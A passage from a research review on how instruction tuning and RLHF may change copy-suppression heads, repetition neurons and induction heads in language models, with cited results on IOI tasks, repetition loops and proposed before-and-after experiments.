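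The Mistral pair comes closest in method. Its developers trained it using PPO and Math-Shepherd, a learned reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution and was built without human annotations. The pair therefore shows how PPO with a learned reward can affect the overall strength of a model's signals, but it provides no evidence about training on human preferences or about individual heads.

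Whether repetition affects the reward could matter more for copy suppression than the choice between PPO, GRPO and DPO. A direct test would train three copies of one SFT model on the same prompts, one against a reward model fitted to human rankings, one against checked answers, and one with more SFT. It would then measure the same copy-suppressing heads in all three.

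## Copying and repetition measured in instruction-tuned models

Researchers have directly measured name copying and repetition in several post-trained models, but few ran the same test on the base model. They identified some heads that may suppress copying in assistants and found that assistants tend to repeat themselves less than base models. No published study appears to have measured a copy-suppression head before and after instruction tuning or RLHF.

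### Mary and John in EuroLLM

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) ran the indirect object identification (IOI) task on EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, a small multilingual assistant. The model got 99.9% of the sentences right, with an average logit difference of 5.26. Base GPT-2 small also scores above 99% when the test only compares the two names, so accuracy is too close to the maximum to show much effect from post-training.

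They then forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen earlier token, and measured how the logit difference changed. The largest change came from head 14 in layer 20 of 24 (counting from one). When the final "to" attended to the first "John" through this head, the logit difference rose by more than 57%, or about 3 logits.

A name mover attending to "John" would have copied it and favoured the wrong answer. This head may instead lower the logit of "John" directly, as L19H1 does in GPT-2 medium, or it may send a signal that makes later heads avoid "John". Alternatively, it may normally attend to "Mary" and lower that logit, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small, so moving its attention elsewhere would help. Head 12 in the same layer fits this last explanation best, because it improved the answer when it attended to either mention of "John" and also when it attended to tokens just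 before the names.

Maka and colleagues do not themselves infer that these are suppressing heads. They plot only the changes that raised the logit difference, so it is unclear whether forcing the heads to attend to "Mary" would lower it. Measuring the logits of "Mary" and "John" separately would show which explanation is right.

The base version of EuroLLM 1.7B is also public, so repeating the experiment on it would allow a comparison before and after instruction tuning. This would take little compute, because Maka and colleagues used gradients to predict which combinations of head and token matter, and the top 3% of their ranking included every combination that changed the logit difference by more than 0.60. A base model from another family would be a poor substitute. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared IOI in pretrained models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE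 families, each with about 1 billion active parameters, and found that even the type of attention pattern behind the answer differed between them.

Another experiment on EuroLLM shows that a little training can change what a head contributes. Maka and colleagues trained only the query and key weights of single heads, so that the heads attended more to the words that determine the gender of a German pronoun. For one head, this raised accuracy on a pronoun test from 83.1% to 85.9%, nearly as much as forcing its attention did, and hardly changed general translation quality. For another head, training had less than a third of the effect of forcing. Post-training could redirect a suppressing head in the same way.

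### Which other results concern assistants

Most IOI results on newer models seem to come from base versions. Mueller and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 0.5B completed 99% of IOI sentences with the right name, and Gemma 2 2B 83%. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched for the IOI circuit in Llama 3 8B. None of these model names includes the "Instruct" or "IT" that the developers add to the names of instruction-tuned versions.

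*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines the instruction-tuned 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Negating a prompt should make a model abandon its original answer. To find which attention heads contribute to this change, the researchers replaced selected heads' outputs on the negated prompt with their outputs on the original prompt. Replacing the outputs of five heads in the larger model undid 21.4% of the shift from the original answer to the alternative, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the smaller model, five separately chosen heads undid 29.5%, compared with 12.0% for random heads.

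One head in the larger model, L31H13, resembles a copy-suppression head more closely. Restoring only what it read from the answer tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative about 3% less probable. So the negation shifts the head's effect against a possible answer in the prompt, but the head may only be promoting that answer less strongly than it does without the negation. A copy-suppression head would also lower the probability of other words that the model is about to repeat, in sentences without any negation.

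### Repetition neurons and induction heads

Copy suppression limits the repetition of single words. Language models can also fall into loops in which they repeat whole sentences, and some MLP neurons help to cause this. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for such neurons in four pretrained models: Gemma 2B, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 1.8B. They had each model write 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. For each neuron *n* they calculated

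$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n-a_n$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition begins, and $\bar a_n$ is its average over the next 30. The repetition neurons are those with the largest difference. They are most common in the last layer, with a second peak in the middle layers, and the strongest ones in Gemma 2B became more active as the loop continued.

Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Adding 1 to their activations in ordinary text caused more loops. In one example, Gemma 2B finished the sentence it was writing before copying earlier sentences. Strengthening random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so repetition can also result from general disruption.

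Induction heads are an obvious source of this copying. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) removed repetition neurons and induction heads, mainly from Llama 3.1 8B, again apparently the base version. They found induction heads by repeating random sequences of 50 tokens and measuring how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repeat. The model had to learn from examples to label strings such as "XHXH" as "Foo" and strings without a pattern as "Bar".

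With ten examples, the share of repeating strings that the model labelled correctly fell by 77 percentage points after removing the top 3% of induction heads, and by 43 points after removing 250 repetition neurons from the last fifth of the layers. Removing both lowered the corresponding share by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons.

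These figures overstate the damage, because part of the drop came from the model answering "Bar" more often. Without the induction heads, its accuracy on strings without a pattern rose by 15 points. The test had equal numbers of the two kinds of string, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. With five examples, accuracy on strings with a pattern fell by 64 points, but overall accuracy fell by only 14.

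Removing the late neurons reduced the number of loops in generated text by up to 40%, but it also lowered scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by 3.6 to 12.0 points. Removing repetition neurons from the middle layers also reduced loops, and changed BLEU scores by less than one point. Removing induction heads reduced loops too, but removing random heads also did so to some extent, and loops became more common again when Doan and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads.

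Post-training could therefore reduce repetition without strengthening any copy-suppression head. Weakening neurons in the middle layers would do less harm to other abilities than weakening induction heads, because learning from examples and the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small both depend heavily on those heads.

### How often base and instruct models repeat themselves

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, compared base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo and Pythia families with their instruction-tuned versions. They asked for more facts than exist, for example by starting a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They counted how many items were correct, invented or repeated. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the result.

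The instruction-tuned models repeated themselves less on average and invented more. Dolly, the instruction-tuned version of Pythia, had received less fine-tuning than Llama and OLMo, and it changed less. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its instruction-tuned version produced fewer items of every kind because it more often stopped early or changed the subject.

Stronger copy suppression would cause a model to replace repeated facts with invented ones, since lowering the probability of a word already on the list makes other words more likely. But larger models and models with more pretraining also shifted from repetition to invention, so the shift doesn't require a mechanism specific to post-training. Instruction-tuned models are also more likely to end an answer early. Ivgi and colleagues found that most lists began with correct items, continued with invented ones and ended in repetition, so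 a model that stops sooner has less opportunity to repeat itself.

A fair comparison would measure repetition at the same position in the list, counting only answers that reached that position. It would also separate loops from repeated facts, since *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that different kinds of repetition are sustained by distinct mechanisms. Post-training does not eliminate loops. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one by Gemini 2.5 Pro in the code editor Cursor, but describes such cases as uncommon.

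### Training a model to repeat more or less

The closest experiment to a before-and-after test of repetition trains Llama 3.1 8B to repeat itself more or less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, did this with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. They used 26 MLP neurons whose activity distinguishes repetitive text, and found the main directions along which this activity varies. To compare the directions in the base model, $U_0$, with those in a trained model, $U_t$, they calculated

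$$S=\frac{1}{r}\left\lVert U_0^\top U_t\right\rVert_F^2$$

where *r* is the number of directions and the double bars with *F* mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both sets of directions span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular. The last column of the table shows how well the base model's directions separate repetitive from ordinary text in the trained model, relative to the trained model's own directions.

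| Training | Goal | Overlap with base | Average angle | Separation using base directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | more repetition | 0.69 | 28° | 0.94 |
| SFT | less repetition | 0.71 | 26° | 0.94 |
| DPO | more repetition | 0.96 | 4° | 1.10 |
| DPO | less repetition | 0.92 | 7° | 1.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | more repetition | 0.60 | 36° | 0.90 |
| SFT, then DPO | less repetition | 0.60 | 35° | 0.71 |

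Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT rewrites the internal structure behind a behaviour, whereas DPO mostly changes how strongly the model uses it. The overlaps show a clear contrast, though weaker training under DPO could also have contributed to it. "Rewrites" is a strong word for the SFT results. Nine directions captured most of the variation in the base model, and two random sets of nine directions in a space of 26 would have an average overlap of 9/26, or 0.35. The SFT overlap of 0.70 is about halfway between that chance level and no change. The base model's directions also separated repetitive text from other text 94% as well as the directions found after SFT.

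Running DPO after SFT did not restore the directions. A typical assistant goes through both stages, so its repetition neurons have probably changed more than the results for DPO alone indicate.

They also examined ten pairs of released base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. For each model, they increased the activity of its own repetition neurons and measured how quickly repetition became more likely. This sensitivity was higher after post-training in seven pairs, and its average rose from 0.16 to 0.24, though the smallest Qwen model accounted for about half of the rise. So the lower repetition that Ivgi and colleagues observed probably doesn't mean that assistants have lost the mechanism that produces loops. However, released pairs differ in many ways, and the selected neurons are not the same in both models.

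The method would miss most changes in suppression. It selects neurons that are more active in repetitive text, examines no attention heads, and in one of its two measures discards the sign of a neuron's contribution. Still, the models that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained to repeat less would be good for testing copy-suppression heads, because the training had a known goal and started from a base model.

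### How post-training could change copying and suppression

Four features of post-training could plausibly affect these circuits. All four effects are hypotheses, and they could occur together or partly cancel.

**Restating the user's words.** Assistants often repeat names and phrases from a question, which should reward copying during SFT. How much depends on what the base model already predicts. Suppose it gives a repeated word probability *p*, and in the training answers that word comes next with frequency *q*. If suppression lowers the word's logit by a small amount δ, the expected loss changes by approximately

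$$\delta\,(q-p)$$

Suppression reduces the loss only if the model predicts repeats too often. If the base model assigns repeats a 40% probability and they occur 50% of the time, SFT will favour stronger copying, weaker suppression or both. If they occur 30% of the time, it will favour weaker copying, stronger suppression or both. A researcher could measure the model's probability *p* and the actual frequency *q* on the instruction data before training. If *q* were higher than *p* but the name movers grew no stronger and the suppressing heads no weaker, that would count against the hypothesis. Training a second copy of the model on answers that paraphrase the question would show whether restating the user's words is the cause.

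Human raters probably dislike answers that repeat themselves in loops, so a reward model may score them low. Adding loops to good answers and scoring both versions would test this. Even a strict reward model has little effect if the SFT model almost never loops, because reinforcement learning can penalize only what the model produces. If RLHF reduces loops by strengthening copy suppression, removing the suppressing heads should increase repetition more in the RLHF model than in the SFT model it came from. If the RLHF model still avoided loops without those heads, or avoided them only by stopping earlier, another mechanism would be responsible.

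If post-training makes the predictions formed in earlier layers more confident, a copy-suppression head should suppress more even if its weights are unchanged. This may have happened in GPT-2 small after fine-tuning on IOI sentences. If the added confidence arises in layers after the head, suppression should stay the same. A researcher could test this by repeating Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiment on a base model and its assistant version, then plotting the head's effect against the strength of the prediction that reaches it. If both models follow the same curve, only the head's input has changed. Different curves would mean that the head itself or another of its inputs has changed.

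This explanation may not apply to every suppressing head. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a tiny model in which a suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head. The suppressing head helps calibrate the copying, but it doesn't receive the copying head's output, so it can't respond directly to a stronger copying signal. Further training did not easily change the suppressing head's function, which is limited evidence that copy suppression can be stable once a model has learned it.

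**Chat-format tokens.** A head's attention weights add up to one, so attention to chat-format tokens leaves less for names. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that 43% to 78% of all heads in pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters already put most of their attention on the first token of a prompt. A shift of attention to chat-format tokens can explain a loss of suppression only if forcing the suppressing head's attention back to the name restores the suppression.

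Circuit searches should treat plain-text and chat-formatted prompts separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a circuit from an equal mixture of two tasks could be faithful to both, even though a circuit from either task alone was not. A search that mixes the two formats could likewise find one faithful circuit even when the model uses different heads for each format.

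Dahiya and Blondin used a simpler test that doesn't require finding attention heads. They replaced the internal state at the second "John" with random noise in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M. In the fully trained model, the logit difference fell from 3.79 to −0.34, so the model had relied on that position to avoid predicting "John". Early in training, when copying outweighed suppression, the same noise raised the difference from −0.75 to 0.17. Running this test on a base model and the assistant trained from it, in both formats, would show whether the assistant still uses the repeated name to find the right answer.
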